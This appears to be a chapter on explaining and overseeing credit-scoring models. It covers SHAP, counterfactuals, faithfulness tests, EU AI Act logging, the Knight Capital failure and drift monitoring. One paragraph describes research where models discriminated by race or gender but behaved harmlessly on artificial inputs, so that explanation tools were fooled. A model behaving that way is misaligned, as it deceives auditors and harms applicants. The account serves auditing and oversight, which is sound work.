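The sum runs over every group S of inputs that doesn't contain i, including the empty group. The total number of inputs is n, and |S| is the number in S. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and all others take the typical values. The second bracket is therefore the change in score when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

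With three inputs there are eight scores to compute:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 680 |
| Debt | 650 |
| Missed payments | 620 |
| Years in job | 660 |
| Debt and missed payments | 580 |
| Debt and years in job | 630 |
| Missed payments and years in job | 600 |
| All three | 560 |

Adding missed payments lowers the score by 60 points when the group is empty, by 70 when it contains debt, by 60 when it contains years in job, and by 70 when it contains both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the Shapley value is −(60/3 + 70/6 + 60/6 + 70/3) = −65. The same calculation gives −35 for debt and −20 for years in job. The three values add up to −120, and the calculation splits the extra 10 points lost when debt and missed payments occur together equally between the two.

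A lender using SHAP would tell the applicant that missed payments were the main reason it refused her. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation would need more than a million scores, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Exact shortcuts exist for some models, such as decision trees. SHAP normally compares the applicant with a whole dataset rather than with one typical person.

### Finding a change that would have been enough

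The Vienna court's other option, telling CK how different data would have changed the result, is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), who proposed the method with the GDPR in mind, treat it as a search for the smallest change to the file that produces the desired output. For the lender, the problem is:

minimise Σ |x′(k) − x(k)| / s(k), subject to f(x′) ≥ 600

Here x is the applicant's file, x′ is an altered file and f is the model. The spread s(k) measures how much input k typically varies between applicants, so that percentage points of debt and years of work can be added together. The original version by Wachter and colleagues replaces the condition with a penalty, λ(f(x′) − 600)², and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target.

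Suppose the spreads are 20 points for debt, one missed payment and four years in the job. If the lender changes one input at a time, it finds:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Debt from 50% to 30% | 600 | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| Missed payments from two to none | 630 | 2/1 = 2.0 |
| Years in job from one to nine | 600 | 8/4 = 2.0 |

Removing only one missed payment gives 595, so she would still be refused. No combination of changes is better than the one in the first row. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan if her debts had been 30% of her income.

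The two methods identify different inputs, and both describe the model correctly. Missed payments account for most of the gap between the applicant and a typical approved one, while reducing her debt is the smallest change that would get her approved. The second explanation is probably more useful to her, since she can pay off debts but cannot undo a missed payment. An applicant who believes the missed payments in her file are a mistake would prefer the first.

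A counterfactual also depends on choices that the applicant doesn't see. If the lender used a spread of 5 points for debt, the same reduction would count as 4.0, and changing either of the other inputs would look easier. She would also score 600 with debts of 40% and five years in the job, at a distance of 1.5. The explanation is true only of the current model. If the provider retrains it in January, an applicant who has spent a year reducing her debts to 30% may find that this is no longer enough.

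### Testing whether an explanation matches the model

CK received information that was easy to understand but apparently did not describe the assessment that led to her being refused. Researchers call the missing property faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

A common test of faithfulness is to replace the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes more than when other inputs are replaced. If the lender resets the applicant's missed payments to the typical value, her score rises by 70. Resetting debt raises it by 40, and resetting years in job raises it by 20. This order matches the Shapley values, so the attribution passes the test.

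Replacing parts of an input can produce one unlike any in the model's training data, and the model's output for it may have little to do with the original decision. Hooker and colleagues (2019) therefore removed the parts of images that explanation methods ranked as most important, then retrained the model before measuring the loss of accuracy. Several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) instead replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should then change, but some methods produced almost the same picture as before.

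A provider can also exploit the artificial files that explanation software generates by varying a real case. Slack and colleagues (2020) used datasets that included one of German loan applicants to build models that decided real cases by race or gender but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single case, could then point to the harmless input as the reason. A provider could easily mislead an authority that receives only the explanations, which is a good argument for the Court's rule that disputed material must go to someone who can examine it.

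Even honest and faithful explanations can disagree. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with a different approved customer, whose debts are 10% of income and who has missed one payment and spent five years in the job. That customer scores 685, which is 125 points more than the applicant. The Shapley values divide this gap into −75 for debt, −30 for missed payments and −20 for years in job. Debt is now the main reason, although the applicant, the model and the method are the same. This attribution also passes the replacement test, so the test can't be used to choose between the two explanations. Resetting her debt to the new customer's level raises her score by 80 points, while resetting missed payments raises it by only 35.

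*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) proposed ways to measure such conflicts. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that both explanations rank in the same position. For the top two inputs, the lender's two attributions have a feature agreement of 100% and a rank agreement of zero. Most of the practitioners interviewed for the paper had come across disagreements in their work, and they tended to resolve them by habit or by preference for a familiar method.

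When a refusal letter lists "the factors that lowered your score most", whoever picks the customer the applicant is compared with can decide which factor comes first. A lender could limit this discretion by fixing the comparison in advance, using it for every applicant and stating it in the letter.

### What attributions cannot reliably tell an applicant

An applicant who reads that debt lowered her score will probably infer that reducing her debt would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this inference can be no better than a guess.

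Their result covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the comparison data. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the comparison case to the actual one.

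The problem is easiest to see in a model whose only input is debt, where completeness forces the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 560, the attribution is zero. But the score could still be rising or falling steeply around her level of debt, as long as scores at other debt levels keep the average at 560. The attribution therefore doesn't show how a small change in her debt would affect her score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with many inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant's file, there is a sufficiently flexible model that has both.

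They state the consequence as a result about tests. Suppose someone looks only at an attribution and has to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Let the sensitivity and specificity of her rule be the rates at which it is guaranteed to recognise each of the two cases, whichever model she faces. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that is guaranteed to recognise falling scores 90% of the time can be guaranteed to recognise rising ones at most 10% of the time. Tossing a weighted coin does equally well. The theorem requires comparison data that include cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and a model class that can bend in several places, as ordinary neural networks can. It doesn't hold for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can mislead even for much simpler models than neural networks: for a family of one-input polynomials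 with randomly drawn coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

To test whether worst-case models occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. They varied one input at a time around 20 examples, usually by up to 10% of its range, to see how the model actually behaved. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction of useful change and at finding inputs to which the model was insensitive. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as taking its gradient, sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

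The experiments make the theorem hard to dismiss for neural networks, although a lender may know more about its model than the theorem assumes. If the provider built the model so that extra debt can never raise a score, the applicant can safely infer that more debt won't help her. But she can infer this from the design without any attribution.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the doubt to other kinds of explanation. It formally defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down the set of models that could have produced it. The paper finds that gradients and counterfactuals fail this standard for differentiable functions in general, and that SHAP fails it for decision trees. It also derives conditions under which explanations become informative, which amount to assuming that the model is simpler. The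 standard is demanding for a refusal letter, because an applicant who learns that debts of 30% would have been enough has learned something true about her own case even if she knows little about the rest of the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To advise the applicant on debt, the lender could score her file at 20 different levels of debt and report the results. This takes little computation for anyone with access to the model. It also suggests using attributions to describe how an applicant differs from a stated comparison, and direct trials to support any advice about what to change.

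### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks the lender should avoid most of these problems by using an interpretable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues against explaining an opaque model with a simpler stand-in. If the stand-in always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. Otherwise, the stand-in is wrong about some cases, and an applicant cannot know whether hers is one of them.

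Rudin's second argument is against the common assumption that an interpretable model must make more mistakes. She says that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or missed payments, the difference is often small once someone has prepared the data carefully. Many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. One of her examples is a 2018 competition held by FICO, a US credit-scoring company, to explain opaque models of home-equity loans. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported accuracy comparable to that of neural networks.

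The argument about stand-ins is strong, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. A counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the real model is true of that model, however opaque it is. The claim about accuracy is empirical, and the lender would have to test it on its own applicants. If the best interpretable model got 5.5% of cases wrong instead of 5%, the lender would make 50 more mistakes a month but could explain every decision. Rudin accepts that building interpretable models can take more computation and expertise. The case for them is also weaker for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself.

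Other critics question whether "interpretable" describes a clear class of models. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs, or with heavily processed ones, may be no easier to understand than a compact neural network. Even if reviewers can understand a model, only experiments with people can show whether it helps them make better decisions.

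The applicant's example also suggests that even when a simple model removes doubt about what was computed, someone has to decide which of several true answers to give. Her model fits on one line, yet its Shapley values changed with the choice of comparison customer, and the counterfactual pointed to a different input. The Court of Justice would require a decision about which answer to give anyway, since handing over a formula doesn't count as an explanation.

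Rudin's position seems the right starting point for ordinary credit scoring. The data are in tables, the stakes for applicants are high, and it is reasonable to ask a provider that wants to use an opaque model to show how many errors the model avoids.

### What a faithful explanation of one decision leaves out

Even if the lender adopts the one-line model and explains every refusal faithfully, the applicant won't learn whether her score is right. Her two missed payments lower her score by 65 points relative to a typical approved customer's, whether or not people who miss two payments go on to default.

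Explanations can expose some errors. An applicant who reads that her debts equal 50% of her income may see that the real figure is 5% and complain that somebody entered her income wrongly. But the lender cannot estimate its error rate from such complaints, because many people never ask for an explanation, and those the model wrongly approved have little reason to.

An explanation also wouldn't reveal a change in what the scores mean. Suppose 8% of borrowers with a score of 600 default in the year the lender introduces the model, and 12% default in a later year, after unemployment rises. The formula hasn't changed, so an applicant with the same file gets the same score and explanation in both years. The lender may notice something if it tracks attributions over thousands of applications, but then it is using them as population statistics.

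Differences between groups are just as hard to see from a single file. The one-line model has no input for self-employment, so its explanations never mention it. A salaried and a self-employed applicant with the same debts, missed payments and years in the job receive identical letters. But the model may be wrong far more often about self-employed applicants, perhaps because a year of self-employment predicts repayment less well than a year in a salaried job.

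The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to see a year's worth of other people's scores so that she could at least verify the explanation of her own score. The Court of Justice did not give her a right to that list. It left an authority or a court to decide how much of such data an applicant may see.

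## Logs, stop functions and fallback procedures

An authority can check a disputed explanation only if someone kept a record of the decision. A lender needs the same record when an applicant complains months after being refused a loan. If the record shows a fault, a person or a program must be able to correct or stop the system, and the lender needs another way to handle applications in the meantime.

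### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose the lender refused the applicant with the score of 560 in November, the provider retrained the model in January, and the applicant complained in June. An analyst who runs her file through the current model may get 590 or 620, but he can't explain the refusal from either score. He needs the log, the record that the system made automatically at the time of the decision.

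| What the log must hold | Entry for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Case number and time | Application 48213, 12 November, 10:42 |
| Inputs as the model received them | Debts 50% of income, two missed payments, one year in job |
| Versions of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs | Model 3.2, form 7 |
| Output | 560 |
| Threshold in force | 600 |
| Explanation shown | Missed payments −65, debt −35, years in job −20, against a typical approved customer |
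| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 opened the file at 14:05 and confirmed the refusal at 14:06 |

The analyst loads version 3.2 from the archive and runs it on the logged inputs. It returns 560, which matches the logged score. He checks that the cut-off that day was 600, then recalculates the attributions to confirm that the refusal letter described the real computation.

Everything is in order until he compares the inputs with her documents and finds that her payslip covered half a month, while the software treated it as a full month's income. So her debts were really 25% of her income. The old model would have given her 680 + 7.5 − 60 − 20 + 2.5 = 610, and the lender should have approved the loan.

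The last row of the table matters too. It records that an officer had the file in front of her and confirmed the refusal within a minute, which many logs would omit. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough where people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or the way people exercised oversight.

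An analyst can reproduce a scoring formula's output by rerunning it, but a language model can produce different text from the same input, so the log has to store the output itself. If the fault lies in the model, the analyst has to examine how the model was produced. *Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the AI Act, describes how identifiers for each dataset and training run let engineers reconstruct that process and the data used.

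### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a credit model has no such list and could plausibly leave the threshold or the explanation out of its logs.

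Article 19 requires providers, like deployers, to keep logs for at least six months. Both Article 19 and the rule for deployers, Article 26(6), which the compliance service Cyberday reproduces, also require a period appropriate to the system's purpose. Six months would be too short here, because a lender that deleted the November entry in May could not answer the complaint in June, and some borrowers default only after a year or more.

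Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the inputs and scores while the lender holds the record of the officer's actions. The analyst needs both sets of records, so the two companies should agree on a shared case number and retention period in their contract.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards would fill in some of the missing detail. The European Committee for Standardization's draft, *prEN 18229-1*, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a narrower aim than reconstructing a particular loan refusal. A log could show that version 3.2 was scoring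 personal loans as intended without including any of the applicant's letter.

The draft counts the absence of an expected change as an event, so a log could show that no officer opened the file before the refusal went out. Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is more general. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, the draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated checks and human intervention. After an error, the log should show what failed, whether the system tried again or switched to a fallback, whom it notified and how it recovered.

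Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the international text had reached the final-draft stage and the European text had reached the enquiry stage, when national members comment. A July data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), still lists both as under development. CEN plans to publish its own standard on 30 May 2027 and, according to its *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* page, the European edition of the international standard on 14 June 2027. Those dates leave providers of credit models about six months before their duties begin.

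CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, adopted an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). This saves time, but comments from the enquiry are held for the next version, so providers may have to build to a text with known faults. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard to gain legal effect under the Act concerns quality management. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets Article 17, but the standard creates no such presumption for logging.

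### Records of an agent's actions

The payslip error could have come from the lender's agent, which collects documents and fills in the file before the model scores it. The model's own log would record debts of 50% but not the source of that figure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, linked AI systems count as one system for classification if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The agent and the model would therefore probably be high-risk together, and the logging duty would cover both.

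An agent's log needs an entry for each action, recording the tool the agent called, the data it passed, the result and the permission it used. For example, an agent may be allowed to read payslips but not to write to employers. If it writes to an employer anyway, an investigator has to find out whether someone granted the access by mistake or the agent used credentials meant for another program. When one agent passes work to another, the entry must also identify the agent that gave the instruction.

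At 50 steps for each of 10,000 applications, the lender would collect 500,000 entries a month. If each takes up 20 kilobytes, that is 10 gigabytes, which costs little to store. Reading them is the expensive part:

| Level of logging | Entries a month | Reading time at one minute each | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 500,000 | About 8,300 hours | Finding the step that misread the payslip |
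| Each session, here one application | 10,000 | About 170 hours | Finding applications that took unusually many steps |
| Daily totals | 30 | Half an hour | Noticing that e-mails to employers have doubled |

If a log stores only session summaries and totals, nobody can recover the individual actions from which software calculated them. A summary of the applicant's session would show only that the agent found a payslip and finished normally. It is therefore sensible to store every action, read the totals, and open the detailed record of a case after a complaint, an unusual total or random selection.

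Whoever misconfigured an agent has a motive to alter its log. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026) proposes signing each entry with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold, and including the previous signature each time:

signature(n) = Sign(key, entry(n), signature(n − 1))

If someone changes entry 17, its signature no longer matches. Signing the altered entry again doesn't hide the change, because signature 18 incorporates the old signature 17.

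The article, whose author is building a tool of this kind, gives logs no value as evidence if someone could have altered them unnoticed. That goes too far, since an investigator can compare a log with letters and bank records, and Article 12 doesn't mention tampering. But signing the entries, as it proposes, is a simple precaution for an agent that can write to its own server. Anyone who holds the key can still rewrite the whole chain, so the lender should deposit copies of the signatures with an outsider. Signing also can't make an entry true, so the misread income would carry a valid signature.

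### Keeping less personal data

A log that allows someone to reconstruct a refusal also duplicates the applicant's financial data and records part of a credit officer's working day. Under the GDPR, organisations must collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period applies unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. According to VDE's summary, the international draft allows user identities in logs only where privacy permits, calls for rules on who may read, write or delete entries, and reserves long-term storage for logs that the law requires.

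The lender can reduce the conflict by replacing names with case numbers and keeping the list that links them in a separate system that only complaints staff can open. It can also log a reference to the payslip instead of a copy. It can keep the seven rows of the table for several years but delete the agent's correspondence much sooner, since keeping the full correspondence is harder to justify once the period for complaints has passed.

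Removing an entry would break the chain of signatures, so the lender can sign a fingerprint of each entry. The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the entry's text and a random number. The lender can later delete the text and the random number but keep the fingerprint. If the fingerprint were calculated from the text alone, someone could work out a deleted income by trying one figure after another until the fingerprint matched.

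Removing identities would protect applicants' privacy better, and the lender could still count errors. But the lender could no longer find the entry for application 48213 if the applicant complained. She has an interest in the lender keeping that record, even though it contains her data.

### From one override to a full stop

Besides the override and the stop function that Article 14 requires, the lender has options that affect more than one case but are less drastic than stopping the system.

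An override corrects one decision. The officer approves the applicant with the misread payslip, and every other application proceeds as before. An override works best before the letter goes out. It is unsuitable for a repeated fault, because the officer would have to find each affected file.

The lender can instead raise the cut-off score from 600 to 620. This would prevent some bad loans but would also refuse more people who would have repaid. If the lender doesn't yet know which kind of error has increased, it would do better to send all applications scoring between 580 and 620 to officers. Reviewing 1,500 such applications a month at 20 minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of nearly four officers who each spend 140 hours a month on files.

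Returning to an earlier version makes sense when errors rose just after an update, which the version numbers in the log can show. The lender must restore the old cut-off and the software that prepares the inputs along with the old model file. If the form now collects annual income and the old model uses monthly income, the income figure will be twelve times too high for every applicant. An earlier version is unlikely to help if the applicants have changed but the model hasn't.

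Halting the system stops all its automatic decisions. This is the right response when the fault is serious, its cause is unknown, and errors are accumulating faster than people can correct them.

### A safe state and another way to do the work

The safe state after a halt depends on the task. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of a smart insulin pump in its guide to the article. A faulty sensor could lead the system to propose the wrong dose. Switching the pump off could also harm the patient, who may instead need a fixed dose set by a doctor and an alarm that calls for help.

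At the lender, a safe halt means that no further decision takes effect, no application disappears, and staff know which letters and payments have already gone out. Stopping the agent requires extra care because the halt may come after it has written to an employer but before it has filed the reply. Staff can see from its log where they should take over.

Once the model is stopped, processing all 10,000 applications by hand at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours a month, the work of 24 officers. If the lender has kept only four, they can process 1,680, leaving more than 8,300 people waiting at the end of the month. The lender's head of credit risk would hesitate to stop the model even at an error rate of 8%.

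A simple scorecard that gets 6% of cases wrong would change her calculation, because switching to it would mean 600 errors a month instead of 800, and nobody would have to wait. But the lender has to keep the scorecard working, test it on current applicants, and practise the switch. An untested fallback can make matters worse, as happened at a US broker in 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

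Knight Capital used a program called SMARS to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send these to trading venues. SMARS was a conventional order router, and nothing in the official account of its failure involves machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave this account in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

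In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and never retested the function. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg.

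On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, which kept sending out smaller orders because it no longer detected when the originals were complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost over $460 million.

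Knight had a record of the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display that limit, raise an alarm or block orders, and it fell behind when volumes were high. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

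Explaining individual orders would have done little to limit the loss, because each came from a genuine customer order and the fault was that the server sent too many. The SEC pointed out that Knight lacked a simpler control, which was to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The lender could similarly compare the number of letters sent with the number of applications received.

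The Knight case also counts against the view in aai-institute's *Human Oversight* that intervention must remain human-driven. People at Knight were already watching, but they needed a program that would block orders once the firm reached a preset limit. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. A lender could similarly have its software hold all refusal letters whenever the hourly number doubles. A false alarm would do little harm, since it would only delay some letters until an officer had looked.

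Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The firm had a warning sign ten months before the failure, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system and added a check of test data to a recovery checklist, but it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

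## Statistical monitoring of errors and drift

A program that holds back letters when their hourly number doubles would catch a sudden surge in refusals, but not a gradual rise in a credit model's error rate from 5% to 7%. At some 330 decisions a day, that rise adds about seven mistakes daily, too few for anyone to notice by reviewing individual files. The head of credit risk can detect it only by comparing large batches of cases. She needs the logged inputs and scores to do this, along with any available labels, but she doesn't need explanations of individual scores.

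### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for the contents of an application file and Y for the outcome, default or repayment. A model learns from cases in which X and Y go together in a certain pattern, and different parts of that pattern can change:

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of files, P(X) | The chance of default for a given file, P(Y given X) | An advertising campaign attracts more self-employed applicants |
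| Label shift | The share of applicants who default, P(Y) | What the files of defaulters and repayers look like, P(X given Y) | Defaulters make up 12% of applicants instead of 8%, but their files look the same as before |
| Concept shift | The chance of default for a given file, P(Y given X) | Often the mix of files | After unemployment rises, 12% of borrowers with a score of 600 default instead of 8% |

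Real changes often fit more than one row. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

The classification also depends on what the lender records. An analyst who sees only the one-line model's three inputs would take the campaign for concept shift, because the model now makes more errors on applicants with the same debts, missed payments and years in the job. If the lender also records each applicant's type of employment, the campaign shows up as covariate shift. Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that covariate shift can be detected from inputs alone, whereas detecting concept shift requires labels.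 The lender therefore has a good reason to log a few facts that the model doesn't use.

### Comparing this month's applicants with those at launch

Banks commonly check for changes in their applicants with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into groups and calculates:

PSI = Σ (P(j) − q(j)) × ln( P(j) / q(j) )

Here q(j) is the share of applicants in group j at launch, and P(j) is the share now. If the self-employed rise from 10% to 30% of applicants, the PSI for employment type is (0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7/0.9) + (0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.27. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

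du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, report criticism of this rule because it ignores both the number of applicants and the number of groups. With ten groups and only 100 current applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09.

A two-sample test takes the number of applicants into account. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

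D = max |F(launch, x) − F(now, x)|

F(x) is the share of applicants whose value is x or less. Suppose the lender compares 10,000 applicants at launch with 10,000 this month:

| Debts as a share of income | Launch | This month | Launch, cumulative | This month, cumulative | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 25% | 23% | 25% | 23% | 2 |
| 20% to 29% | 25% | 24% | 50% | 47% | 3 |
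| 30% to 39% | 20% | 21% | 70% | 68% | 2 |
| 40% to 49% | 15% | 16% | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| 50% or more | 15% | 16% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

D is 0.03. For samples of n and m cases, the threshold at the 5% level is roughly 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)), which is 0.019 here, so the test detects a change. The PSI for the same table is only 0.004, so the change is real but too small to matter much. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues with 100,000 customers in each sample, a rise in the share of men from 50% to 50.5% gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank would reject stability at any usual significance level.

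They suggest measures that don't depend on sample size. The simplest is the overlap, Σ min(q(j), P(j)), which is 97% for the debt table and 80% for type of employment. A board member could understand that figure without training in statistics.

The lender cannot tell from any of these numbers whether the model has got worse. If the self-employed stopped applying, the PSI would be infinite, because one group would be empty, yet the error rate would fall to 4%. The meaning of an input can also change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing purposes, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, distinguishes between changes that a test can detect, changes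 that affect information the classifier uses, and changes that worsen a particular measure of performance.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. They simulated the deployment of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, and applied a two-sample test that works on many variables at once. At one hospital, the test detected changes in the number of two kinds of blood test done. These changes made the model worse for patients with respiratory diseases, lowering by about 12 percentage points the probability that it ranked a patient who died above one who survived. The test found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but with a 14-day moving window it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. A lender that compares only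 whole years could similarly miss a shift that lasts a month.

### How many labels it takes

To establish harm directly, the lender has to count errors. Suppose it wants a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the error rate is still p₀ = 5%, and detects a rise to p₁ = 7% with a probability of 80%. The number of labelled cases it needs is approximately:

n = ( 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

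The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The result is (0.358 + 0.215)² / 0.0004, or about 820 cases. At the old error rate, the lender would expect 41 errors among them, and it raises the alarm at 52 or more. Detecting a rise to 8% would take about 380 cases, while detecting a rise to 6% would take about 3,100.

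The lender receives the 820 applications needed for the test in two and a half days, but it takes much longer to learn which borrowers default. Banks usually count a customer as having defaulted after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to du Pisanie and colleagues, so the lender knows the full outcome of January's loans only the following January. If the error rate rose to 7% at the start of that period, the model will have made about 2,400 extra mistakes by then. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, although some people who miss one go on to repay.

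However long the lender waits, it can't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the 500 wrong outputs a month at launch consist of 300 loans that go bad and 200 refusals of people who would have repaid. If the campaign adds 200 more wrong refusals, the error rate rises to 7%, but the lender still counts 300 bad loans a month.

The lender could fill this gap by granting loans to a random sample of applicants, whatever their score. Mougan Navarro describes this remedy and warns of its economic and social costs. Some of the borrowers will default, which hurts them as well as the lender. The remedy is also slow. If the lender approved 100 applicants a month whom it would otherwise have refused, it would need more than eight months to make 820 such loans, and another year to learn whether the last borrowers defaulted.

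Some mistakes are much quicker to label. On the day a payslip arrives, an officer can compare it with the income in the file. At five minutes each, 820 such checks take about 68 hours, and they would reveal a fault in the agent that reads payslips long before anyone defaults.

### Testing every month without crying wolf

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the lender tests a fresh batch every month and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests it is 93%. Retesting the same data as it accumulates also inflates the rate. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary test set to a false-alarm rate of 10% quickly exceeded that rate under continuous monitoring.

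The lender could divide the 5% among the twelve months and use a stricter threshold in each. It would then need about 1,560 labelled cases a month instead of 820, and the calculation wouldn't cover a thirteenth month.

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a sequential test, which the lender can check as often as it likes:

1. Before release, calculate an upper bound U on the launch error rate from labelled test cases.
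2. As labels arrive, calculate a lower bound L(t) on the average error rate since release. This bound is wide enough to hold at all times t simultaneously, with high probability.
3. Raise the alarm when L(t) > U + ε, where ε is the largest increase the lender will tolerate.

If the error rate never rises by more than ε, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a limit the lender has chosen, such as 5%. The test also works when labels arrive late, in batches.

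This protection slows detection. Suppose the lender has 10,000 test cases, tolerates an increase of one point and calculates U with a simple formula, Hoeffding's inequality. The margin is √(ln(1/0.025) / 20,000), or 1.4 points, so U is 6.4% and L(t) has to exceed 7.4%. A lasting rise to 7% would probably never trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds, which use the fact that rare errors vary little and would cut the margin to about 0.6 points. Even then, detecting the rise would take tens of thousands of labelled loans.

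Tolerating small increases in error spares the lender alarms about harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and fed them to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digits around was the only distortion that consistently reduced accuracy, though it is arguably the least harmful change to a human eye. A test that reacted to any change in the images would also have raised alarms about the harmless distortions.

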